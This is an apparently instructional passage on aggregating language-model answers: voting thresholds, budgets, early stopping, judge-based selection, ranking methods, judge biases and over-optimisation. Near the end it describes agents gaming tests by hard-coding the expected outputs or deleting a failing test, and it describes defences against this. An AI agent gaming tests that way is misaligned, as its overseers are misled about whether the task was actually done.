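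A strict threshold protects less when reviewers share errors. If all five reviewers always made the same decision, every threshold would accept 25 percent of the bad changes, the same as one reviewer. Repeated calls to one model come close to this. Li and Hai found a median latent correlation of 1.00 between such calls, compared with about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families.

They tested the method on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. They chose the thresholds on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a majority vote, 52.50 when they chose k as if errors were independent, and 50.77 when they included the measured correlations. Most of the gain came from accounting for the costs, which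 a designer can do with each model's approval rates and simple arithmetic.

### Why the answers have to match

Votes are easy to count when the answers are option letters or yes-or-no decisions, but numbers need cleaning first. Williams and colleagues counted 0.5 and 1/2 as one answer and dropped outputs with no readable answer. Without such steps, the votes for a right answer can split, as they did for the physics answer in the previous section.

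Longer answers are harder to match. Two programs can do the same job with entirely different code, so Williams and colleagues left programs out of their votes. Choi and colleagues had the same difficulty with news summaries and compared debate with the best single agent rather than with a vote. A coordinator can group texts by meaning, but it may group a right answer with one that differs in a single important detail. Two summaries may also have different strengths that a vote can't combine. For this kind of work, the coordinator has to examine the candidates' content, using a judge, a checker or a model that writes a new answer.

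## How many votes to buy

Each extra vote costs about as much as the one before it but is less likely to change the result. A designer can buy the same number of votes for every question or let the coordinator stop early when a question needs only a few. Extra votes can also lower accuracy, as the previous section explained, so a single vote is sometimes best.

### A fixed budget from a pilot curve

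To set a fixed vote budget, a designer can collect many answers to each pilot question once, then calculate how accurate smaller votes would have been. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, based on 16 answers to each of 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column, calculated from those results, shows how many extra votes it took to get each additional right answer on MATH.

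| Votes | GSM8K | MATH | Extra votes per additional right answer on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 48.8% | |
| 2 | 81.2% | 48.8% | no gain |
| 4 | 86.2% | 62.5% | 22 (from one vote) |
| 8 | 88.8% | 70.0% | 53 |
| 16 | 88.8% | 73.8% | 213 |

The second vote is wasted because it can only agree with the first or tie with it. After that, each step takes more votes and adds fewer right answers. If a right answer is worth 100 times the price of a vote, the designer should buy eight votes for MATH questions. Four are enough for GSM8K, where going from four to eight takes 160 votes per additional right answer. The last step on MATH is a difference of only three questions, so a designer would need a larger pilot set before paying for it.

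Another option is to decide question by question whether to vote at all. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics questions with two models of at most 1 billion parameters. On 3 to 10.5 percent of questions, depending on the model and test, a single answer generated without random sampling was right but a vote of five was wrong. In one of the eight combinations, voting lowered accuracy from 12.5 to 9.5 percent.

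Their remedy is a small classifier that reads the first answer's token probabilities and simple features of the question, then decides whether to buy more votes. If it calls for a vote of N on a share p of the questions, the average cost is

1 + (N − 1) × p

With N = 5 and p = 0.3, the average is 2.2 answers per question instead of five. The classifier cut computation by 36 to 79 percent and kept about 98 percent of the vote's accuracy. The 98 percent figure is uncertain, as the lower bounds of its confidence intervals range from 76 to 86 percent.

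The number of votes a question needs depends mainly on the gap between the shares of its two most common answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that this number grows with the inverse square of the gap. Finding the more common answer therefore takes roughly 16 times as many votes when a model splits 55 to 45 between two answers (a gap of 0.1) as when it splits 70 to 30 (a gap of 0.4). Using the same number of votes for every question gives some questions too many and others too few.

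### Stopping when the winner can't change

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, end a vote among different models as soon as

leader's votes > runner-up's votes + votes still to come

With nine voters, the count can't end before the fifth vote, because five later votes could still beat four equal ones. EMS therefore calls five models at once and adds the others one at a time if necessary. Some possible counts are:

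| Votes counted | Leader | Runner-up | Still to come | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | yes, 5 > 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | no, 4 < 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | yes, 5 > 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | yes, 4 > 3 |

In the last row, three other answers have one vote each, so the leader wins with only four votes.

The nine models included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the questions came from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. EMS called 5.84 models per question on average and used 44 percent fewer tokens than the full vote, with the same average accuracy of 87.0 percent. At least five models have to vote, so the average number of calls could not have fallen much further. Voting stopped after five votes on 90 percent of the GSM8K questions, but on only 33 percent of the harder GPQA questions.

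EMS also looks up similar past questions and starts with the models that most often agreed with the final vote on them. Most of the savings don't depend on this ordering. With a random order, the stopping rule reduced the average number of models queried from nine to 6.32 and saved 31 percent of the tokens. The ordering is most useful for avoiding models that write long answers.

Stopping early can also save time, even though some calls then run one after another. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, EMS took 14 seconds per question, while the full vote took 26 because it had to wait for the slowest of nine models.

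In principle, the early stop always returns the same answer as the full vote. Yet Liu, Yao and colleagues list seven of the 198 GPQA questions on which the early stop was wrong and the full vote right. This can't happen if both count the same answers in the same way, so presumably either the answers or the counting differed. A designer can look for such problems by completing the vote on a small random sample of live questions.

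Even with early stopping, EMS used about nine times as many tokens as the best single model, which scored 84.8 percent, 2.2 points less than the vote. Enlarging the pool from nine models to 13 raised accuracy on GPQA by 1.5 points, or three questions, and used 30 percent more tokens.

### Stopping when the leader is probably the majority

A coordinator can stop sooner if it accepts a small risk that more votes would have changed the winner. The early rules of this kind were for *self-consistency*, a vote among repeated answers from one model. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. The rule uses only the two leading answers and calculates the probability that the leader would stay ahead if voting continued forever. That probability is 93.8 percent after three identical votes and 96.9 percent after four, so with a threshold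 of 95 percent the rule stops at four.

Early-stopping self-consistency, from 2024, is simpler. It samples answers in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. In Liu, Li and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B, with batches of three, it used an average of 4.3 votes on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH, and it was as accurate as a fixed vote of 16 on both.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) takes all the answers into account, including ones that haven't appeared yet. It assumes that the model gives each possible answer to a question with a fixed but unknown probability. It aims to find the answer that would win after infinitely many votes, hence the name.

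The votes so far leave many sets of probabilities possible. The coordinator describes them with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to express uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. If the answers seen so far have N₁, N₂ and so on votes, the distribution is

Dirichlet(N₁ + 1, N₂ + 1, …, 0.3)

where the final 0.3 leaves room for an answer that the model hasn't given yet. The coordinator draws 1,000 sets of shares from this distribution and finds the fraction P in which the current leader has the largest share. It then calculates a *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the votes support the leader:

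Bayes factor ≈ s × P/(1 − P)

Here s is the number of different answers so far. The coordinator stops when the Bayes factor reaches a threshold or the number of votes reaches a maximum.

Suppose the threshold for the Bayes factor is 100 and the first three answers are all 42. The distribution is Dirichlet(4, 0.3), P is 98.9 percent and the Bayes factor is about 89, so the coordinator asks again. If the fourth answer is also 42, P rises to 99.5 percent and the factor to about 204, so the coordinator stops. If the fourth answer is 105, P falls to about 81 percent and the factor to about 8, so the coordinator keeps asking.

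Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on competition mathematics and GPQA, with at least 80 answers per model and question. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, adaptive voting with an average of three answers was as accurate as a fixed vote of ten, and with about ten answers it matched a fixed vote of 100. Token savings were smaller because the rule stops earliest on easy questions, which tend to have short answers. Their rule always matched or beat the 2023 rule.

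A coordinator that waits for each answer before requesting the next is slower than one that requests them all at once. Requesting answers in small batches, as in early-stopping self-consistency, is a reasonable compromise when users are waiting.

### Giving models different weights

The same method can combine several models. Before each vote, the coordinator picks a model at random, with a probability equal to that model's weight. A model with a weight of 0.7 therefore casts about 70 percent of the votes. If the coordinator collects only one vote, it should give the most accurate model all the weight. With many votes, a weaker model can correct some of the stronger one's mistakes, as in Ali's example in the previous section.

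Komiyama and colleagues choose the weights using questions with known answers. The vote is correct on a question if the right answer's weighted share is larger than that of every wrong answer. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the weights, so a standard optimisation program can find the weights that make the vote correct on the most questions. The program can handle about ten models and 1,000 questions. When several sets of weights do equally well, the method uses the one with the largest margin, since a short vote is then less likely to go wrong.

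On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a vote over unlimited attempts would get 27 right with GPT-OSS-20B alone, 25 with Phi-4-reasoning alone, and 28 with the two combined at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. The correct answer to the extra problem is 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave that answer in 14 of 85 attempts but gave 188 more often. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 48 of 160 attempts, more often than any other answer.

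A gain of one problem is little evidence that the weights will work elsewhere. Komiyama and colleagues chose weights for 165 sets of three models on the 2024 competition and used them on the 2025 one. The combination matched or beat its best member in 106 sets and did worse in the other 59. A designer should therefore split the pilot set here, as when choosing the best single model.

### The majority answer can be wrong

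With a stopping rule, the coordinator can only learn which answer the models would give most often, and that answer can be wrong. In the AIME results, the right answer to problem 15 was 735, but GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 both gave 147 most often, and neither gave 735 in their 245 combined attempts. With enough votes, a stopping rule would return 147 with high confidence.

Voting can also produce the right answer when most attempts are wrong. GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 17 of 85 attempts at problem 13, but its wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was still the most common. Overall, its single answers were right 74 percent of the time, and a vote over unlimited attempts would be right 90 percent of the time.

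A designer should check how often a stopping rule agrees with a much larger vote, to see whether it stops too early, and how accurate it is on questions with known answers, to see whether the larger vote is accurate enough to imitate. A rule with 99 percent agreement can still return many wrong answers if the larger vote is also wrong, and lowering the rule's tolerance for error will only make it collect more votes for those answers.

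### Refusing to answer

BARS, the method from Liu, Li and colleagues, can stop early, use the whole budget, or give no answer when it estimates that the budget is too small to separate the leading answers.

After each vote, BARS estimates the gap between the two most common answers and subtracts a margin for sampling error. If the result is above a set threshold, it continues until it sees a long enough run of identical answers, then returns the overall leader. If the gap is still unclear after a set number of votes, BARS checks whether the remaining votes could settle the question. It continues only if

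(K − 1) × exp(−N × d²/2) ≤ tolerated error

where K is the number of different answers, N is the number of votes left and d is the gap after subtracting the margin. Otherwise, it refuses.

With two answers, 100 votes left and a tolerated error of 5 percent, d has to be at least 0.24. With eight votes left and a tolerated error of 2 percent, it has to be at least 0.99, so the votes must be nearly unanimous. On a small budget, BARS therefore either stops early or refuses, and it never reached the middle option in the experiments.

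Liu, Li and colleagues prove limits on the error rate of a stricter version, but it needs far more votes than most designers would buy. It takes roughly 1,600 to 2,000 votes to confirm that a gap of 0.4 is large enough. They therefore used a looser version, which has no proven limit, in their language model experiments. The table compares this looser version with other rules on the Qwen answers from the pilot curve.

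| Rule | GSM8K: answered | Accuracy when answering | Average votes | MATH: answered | Accuracy when answering | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote of 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% | 16 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency, batches of 3 | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS without refusal | 100% | 88.8% | 7.7 | 100% | 73.8% | 11.8 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

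The simple 2024 rule used fewer votes than BARS and answered every question. The reason to use BARS is that it refuses some questions, which raised accuracy on the rest by 5 points on GSM8K and almost 9 on MATH. However, each set had only 80 questions, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Refusal also discarded many right answers. BARS refused 40 MATH questions, and the vote of 16 would have been right on 26 of them, or 65 percent. BARS answered another 40 and got seven wrong. A system that must answer every question shouldn't stop at a refusal.

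A refusal is more useful when the coordinator can pass the question to a stronger model. The vote then becomes the first step of a cascade, and disagreement triggers deferral. On the 40 refused MATH questions, the stronger model would have to be right more than 65 percent of the time to improve on the vote. If it got 36 of them right, overall accuracy would rise from 74 to 86 percent.

The savings depend on how much more a call to the stronger model costs than a vote. BARS used an average of 7.8 votes per MATH question and would send half of the questions to the stronger model. If a call to that model costs as much as 20 votes, the average cost per question is 7.8 + 10 = 17.8 votes, only slightly less than the 20 it would cost to send every question there. If a call costs as much as 100 votes, the average is 57.8 instead of 100.

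The coordinator could also collect more votes from the same model, but this helps only if the right answer has a small lead. Sending refused questions to a person makes sense when avoiding a mistake is worth the person's time. The vote would already have answered many of these questions correctly, so it helps to show the reviewer the leading answers and their vote counts.

### More votes or a stronger model

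A budget for several votes from a cheap model may also cover one answer from a stronger model. The table uses current prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for a question with 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, including any billed reasoning.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One answer | Price in Luna votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.21 cents | 1 |
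| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 4.2 cents | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 16.8 cents | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 21 cents | 100 |

One Astra answer costs as much as five Sol answers of the same length. Suppose Sol is right on 80 percent of a pilot set and Astra on 90 percent, and an adaptive vote with Sol uses three answers on average. The vote costs 12.6 cents, halfway between the cost of one Sol answer and one Astra answer. A coordinator could spend the same amount on average by sending a random half of the questions to each model, which would be right 85 percent of the time. The vote is worth considering only if it is right more often than that.

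If the vote is right 86 percent of the time, it adds 6 percentage points over one Sol answer for an extra 8.4 cents, or $1.40 per additional right answer. Going from the vote to Astra adds 4 points for another 8.4 cents, or $2.10 per additional right answer. The vote is then the best choice when a right answer is worth between $1.40 and $2.10. If the vote is right 84 percent of the time, it is never the best choice. A single Sol answer is better when a right answer is worth less than $1.68, and Astra is better above that.

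The benefit of extra votes can vary by task, as results from Komiyama and colleagues show. On AIME 2025, a vote among five GPT-OSS-20B answers was right 85.4 percent of the time, about the same as one answer from the stronger Qwen3-30B, at 85.8 percent. On GPQA, the five-answer vote reached 70.1 percent, while one Qwen answer reached 72.0 percent. Even with unlimited votes, GPT-OSS-20B would reach only 72.2 percent. An AIME answer can be any of a thousand integers, but a GPQA question has only three wrong options, so wrong votes are more likely to coincide on GPQA.

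The cost of a vote also depends on how many tokens it uses. Across all the tests, GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 3,600 tokens per answer and Qwen3-30B about 7,200, so five GPT-OSS-20B votes used only about 2.5 times as many tokens as one Qwen3-30B answer. A designer should compare the measured cost of whole answers instead of relying on prices per token.

Prompt caching can make it cheaper to stay with one model in a long session, and it also makes repeated votes on a long prompt relatively cheap. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes. With a 50,000-token prompt and 1,000-token answers, the first Claude Fable 5.2 answer costs about 54 cents, and each repeat costs about 5 cents.

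With a model as cheap as Luna, cost rarely limits the number of votes. Sixteen Luna votes cost 3.4 cents, less than one Sol answer. The designer can estimate the highest accuracy Luna voting could reach by collecting several dozen answers to each pilot question and checking how often the most common answer is right. If that accuracy is lower than a single Sol answer's, buying more Luna votes won't close the gap.

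## Picking one answer with a judge or a checker

When a coordinator can't choose by vote, as with programs, proofs or summaries, it can still return one answer unchanged if it has another way to tell which is best.

### Scoring, comparing and testing

A *reward model* is a language model that rates the quality of an answer with a single score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It scores each candidate separately, so eight candidates take eight calls.

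A general-purpose model can also give scores, but they often tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 2026) found that a judge's whole-number scores tied in 27 percent of comparisons between agent runs. They removed the ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.4, the result is 4.4 instead of 4.

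A pairwise judge reads two candidates and picks the better one, which draws attention to the step where they differ. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example of two solutions that count the ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle. Each looks plausible when read alone, and they share almost every step, but one fixes the position of the 7 and gets 8, while the other allows for all seven positions and gets the correct answer, 56.

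A judge can also read a larger group of answers in one call. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two models score 128 of their own answers to each question singly, in pairs or in random groups of four, within the same budget. On mathematics and puzzles, groups of four reached a peak accuracy 2 to 7 points higher than the better of the other two methods. On code, all three methods did about equally well, and groups of eight made the judge's systematic errors worse, so showing a judge every candidate at once is not always best.

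If a task has no tests for a checker to run, a model can write some. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model write short Python checks and then searches for the set that best predicts whether an answer is acceptable. Giving these checks to a model as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 points.

The coordinator can also pick the candidate most similar to the rest, without using a judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested both the answer closest to the average and the *medoid*, the candidate whose embedding has the smallest total squared distance to the others. With ten answers per question, the medoid averaged 55.6 percent across five tests for Qwen2.5-3B and 56.8 percent for Llama3.2-3B, about three or four points better than a vote. But a single Llama answer generated without random sampling scored 58.3 percent. Like a vote, the medoid tends to be wrong when most candidates share a mistake.

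### Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each candidate a strength *w* and assumes that

chance that A beats B = w_A/(w_A + w_B)

Suppose a judge makes 40 comparisons among three candidates:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | A wins 6, B wins 4 |
| B and C | 20 | B wins 16, C wins 4 |
| A and C | 10 | A wins 7, C wins 3 |

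B won 20 of its 30 comparisons, or 67 percent, and A won 13 of 20, or 65 percent. But B had easier opponents, since two-thirds of its comparisons were against C. The model corrects for this by finding strengths at which each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A program can start with equal strengths and keep replacing each one with

new w = wins ÷ sum over opponents of [comparisons/(own w + opponent's w)]

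until they stop changing. With C's strength fixed at 1, A's settles at 3.49 and B's at 3.19. A now ranks first, but it has only a 52 percent chance of beating B in another comparison. A coordinator with money left should spend it on that pair.

The model can also predict the result of a comparison that never happened. Without the ten comparisons between A and C, A would be 6/4 = 1.5 times as strong as B, and B would be 16/4 = 4 times as strong as C. A would then be six times as strong as C and have an 86 percent chance of beating it. Reward models usually use the same formula, with the score as the logarithm of *w*, so if one answer scores a point higher than another, there is a 73 percent chance that people prefer it.

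The coordinator doesn't need to compare every pair of candidates, which would take 190 comparisons for twenty candidates. Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a random ring, compare neighbours, and then compare every candidate with a few leaders. With three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons. *V1* (2026) instead compares candidates whose scores are close, and reports that this works better than pairing at random. However, Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave steadier rankings, perhaps because close pairs are harder to judge.

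A knockout tournament takes even less computation, with seven matches for eight candidates, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best answer. In Guan and Du's tests, the judges preferred the right solution in 78 to 92 percent of matches between a right and a wrong one. If only one of eight candidates is right, its chance of winning the three matches it needs is 48 to 79 percent, assuming the verdicts are independent. The risk is smaller when several candidates are right, and redrawing the bracket made little difference to Guan and Du's results.

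### The gap between producing and recognising a right answer

A system that generates right answers may fail to pick them, even though checking an answer often seems easier than finding one, as when a person follows a proof they could never have discovered. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the *generation–verification gap* as oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the selected answers.

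Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* how wide this gap can become. They took up to 10,000 answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised oracle accuracy from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of their selection methods (a majority vote, a reward model and a vote weighted by reward) was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. On school arithmetic, they read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found more than 90 percent of it sound, so at least there, a better judge would have had good reasoning to recognise.

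A selector could still improve current models' scores considerably. Buvanesh and colleagues note that taking the best of five attempts instead of one adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line agents.

*Selector quality*, written s, measures how much of the available gain a method captures:

s = (accuracy of selected answers − accuracy of a random pick)/(oracle accuracy − accuracy of a random pick)

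A random pick has an s of 0 and a perfect one has an s of 1. The table gives s as a percentage, calculated from Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Kwok and colleagues' results on agents.

| Candidates | Selector | Random pick | Selected | Oracle | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B | Majority vote | 68.4 | 72.2 | 91.9 | 16% |
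| the same | One leading reward model | 68.4 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 18% |
| the same | Weaver, a weighted mix of 33 judges and reward models | 68.4 | 87.7 | 91.9 | 82% |
| 5 command-line runs by GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% |
| 3 software fixes from different models | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |

Weaver gives the most reliable judges the most weight. It estimates their reliability mainly from how often their verdicts agree, so it needs only a few marked answers. The calculation assumes that judges make independent mistakes, which the earlier evidence on voting gives reason to doubt. Weaver also takes a lot of computation, since 33 judges reading 100 answers make 3,300 evaluations per question. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score, which kept about 98 percent of the accuracy.

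A later test of Weaver's scores was less favourable. Iyengar (2026) used them in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* to pick among 4 to 64 answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The top-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time on mathematics, but only about 43 percent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Picking at random among the answers a single judge accepted scored 46 to 49 percent on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72 percent on GPQA for Weaver, with a newer Llama model and a smaller set of questions. The 82 percent in the table is therefore a poor predictor of results on a new task.

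Guan and Du compared several selectors on the same eight GPT-5.2 answers, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge. The last column covers the more open-ended task of suggesting White's 14th move in a grandmaster game. A chess program scored the chosen move in pawns, where higher is better.

| Selector | AIME | HMMT | Chess move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| Reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 1.67 |
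| Pairwise judge, asked five times which is better | 69.3% | 31.2% | 1.52 |
| Five judges with different criteria, each approving or rejecting one answer at a time | 78.0% | 36.6% | 1.86 |
| The same five judges, comparing pairs | 82.7% | 39.8% | 1.98 |

Giving each judge its own criterion, such as logical soundness, helped much more than asking a general question five times. Kwok and colleagues found a smaller benefit on agent runs, where combining three criteria raised the share of correct pairwise verdicts from 75 or 76 percent with any single criterion to 78.3 percent. On the chess task, only the pairwise judges with criteria did better than a vote. HMMT has 93 problems, so a three-point difference is about three problems. The pairwise version needs 70 calls for eight candidates, because five judges read seven matches in both orders, while the approval version needs 40 shorter calls.

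Asking the same judge again eventually stops helping because, as with repeated votes from one model, more calls make it settle more consistently on its usual verdict for a pair, even when that verdict is wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with enough repeated scoring, such consistent mistakes make up 91 to 99 percent of the remaining ranking error. Their best method stopped improving an average of 14.3 points below the oracle. The gap was still about 9 points when the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own agent runs.

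Checking an answer isn't always easier than generating one. To check a date, for example, a model may need to recall the same fact it would need to supply the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and other cases in which models generated better than they checked. The gains from checking also depend on the generator's strength. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found the largest gains for weak to medium generators when GPT-4o was the fixed judge.

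### Judge biases and their remedies

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer the first or second candidate regardless of content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it in 21 judges by showing them each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the bias may differ when a judge reasons first.

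Repeating a question with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge can give the same biased verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly from run to run. A better check is to ask in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two agree. Guan and Du do this and choose at random when the verdicts conflict. In Kwok and colleagues' ring, each candidate appears once in each position, so the bias cancels on average. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, so the precaution was worth taking. The share of verdicts that change with the order also reflects how hard the pairs are for the judge. For the median judge, it rose from 9 percent on everyday requests to 17 percent on harder questions with objectively right answers.

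Judges' preference for longer answers appears to have become a smaller problem. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But they used a single set of instructions, and a judge told to reward thoroughness might behave differently. They did not measure preference for a confident tone, which a designer can test for by rewriting some pilot answers to sound more or less certain and counting how many verdicts change.

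Judges may also favour their own writing. Buvanesh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. Hiding which model wrote each answer is worth doing, but the judge may still recognise the style. Using a judge from another company is a stronger precaution. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced systematic errors in ranking a small Qwen model's answers by using other models as the judge instead of the Qwen model itself.

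A mixed panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls to judges drawn at random from a panel of eight. On GPQA, the nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On mathematics, they changed it by at most 0.3 points. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding judges mostly added votes for the same mistakes.

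A live question has no reference answer for the judge to compare against, so designers should at least test the judge on pairs of answers from their own task. In Norman and colleagues' rankings, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences and 20th at identifying objectively correct answers.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

A judge that is usually right can still choose badly from a large pool, because picking the top score also searches for the answers that the judge overrates most. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answers are right and always score 8 out of 10. Most wrong answers score 3, but 1 percent of all answers are wrong in a way that the judge mistakes for brilliance, and these score 10. The coordinator returns a right answer only if the pool contains at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones. With N candidates, the chance of that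 is

0.99ᴺ − 0.59ᴺ

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected answer is right | 40% | 84% | 91% | 85% | 53% | 37% |

With 100 candidates, the top-scoring answer is worse than a random pick, even though the judge overrates only one answer in a hundred. This effect is called *over-optimisation*. Iyengar proves that, in general, as the pool grows, accuracy approaches the share of answers with the highest possible score that are right.

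Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged the scores of ten leading reward models and picked the highest-scoring of 100 answers. This got 75.4 percent right on mathematics and 41.3 percent on GPQA, compared with 78.0 and 42.9 percent for taking the first answer. Picking at random would have roughly matched the first answer, so the top scores probably went disproportionately to wrong answers, although the small differences could be due to chance.

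A designer can look for this by plotting the accuracy of the selected answer against the number of candidates, as with the voting curve, and then use the number at the peak. Combining judges with different weaknesses can also help, since a wrong answer then has to score well with several of them to be selected.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Tests have a similar limit if they are incomplete. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30 percent of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10 percent of the wrong ones. They accept 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 37 percent of all programs, and 0.30/0.37 = 81 percent of those are correct. If the coordinator picks at random among the accepted programs, its accuracy with N candidates is

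0.81 × (1 − 0.63ᴺ)

This is 73 percent with five candidates and cannot exceed 81 percent. On a harder problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time, the ceiling is 34 percent. *Best of many* works well with such tests only when wrong programs that pass them are much rarer than right ones.

Stronger models can make a fixed set of tests less reliable. Iyengar examined 17 models on short programming tasks, using a more thorough set of tests to identify the correct programs. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had reported the same pattern. A likely reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes that affect only unusual inputs. A designer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure again how many wrong programs the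 tests accept.

Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same code. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one.

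### Choosing among whole agent runs

An agent run may contain hundreds of steps and end in a code patch, a changed database or a finished report. The record of these steps can help a judge decide whether the result is right. Kwok and colleagues describe two runs in which an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Both new queries were faster. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, the agent created a new database and never checked the result on the real one. A judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 attempts, although its written comments mentioned the difference. When the scale was finer and each run's score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the successful run ranked higher in 77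 of 100 attempts.

The gain on software fixes looks smaller against the best single model. The three candidates for each issue came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Selecting among them solved 78.2 percent of the 500 issues, compared with 76.8 percent for Opus alone. That is seven more issues, but it required three runs per issue plus judging. On the command-line tasks, all five runs came from GPT-5.5, so the 3.4-point gain over a single run is also the gain over the best model. A judge much weaker than the agent still helped there.

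A strict filter can hurt results when there are few runs. Iyengar tested a model that estimated whether a patch was correct. Rejecting every patch rated below 50 percent lowered the success rate of a single run from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because some of the rejected patches were correct and the system had nothing else to submit. Using no filter worked best for one run, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A system that must return something can avoid the problem by ranking patches by their rating instead of rejecting them.

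Agents can also pass tests without doing the task. An agent that can read the tests might write code that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fails on everything else. An agent that can edit the tests might delete the one that fails. The coordinator should apply each patch to a clean copy of the project and run tests that the agent could neither see nor change. A judge can then compare the patches that pass, looking for special cases written to satisfy the tests or changes the task didn't require.

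A coordinator that picks one patch can return exactly what it tested. Even a small edit, such as adding a good idea from another patch, would require running the tests again. The parts of the chosen patch come from one run, so they are more likely to share assumptions about the rest of the program. If the patch later causes a fault, an engineer can find the model, instructions and step that produced it, and check whether the same model has made similar mistakes elsewhere.

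## Writing a new answer from several candidates

Synthesis can combine the accurate figures in one report with the sound reasoning in another, which is impossible when the coordinator returns one candidate unchanged. But the model that writes the new answer, the *writer*, may just copy a candidate, so we can't assume that a newly written answer combines several.

### From the candidates to the final text

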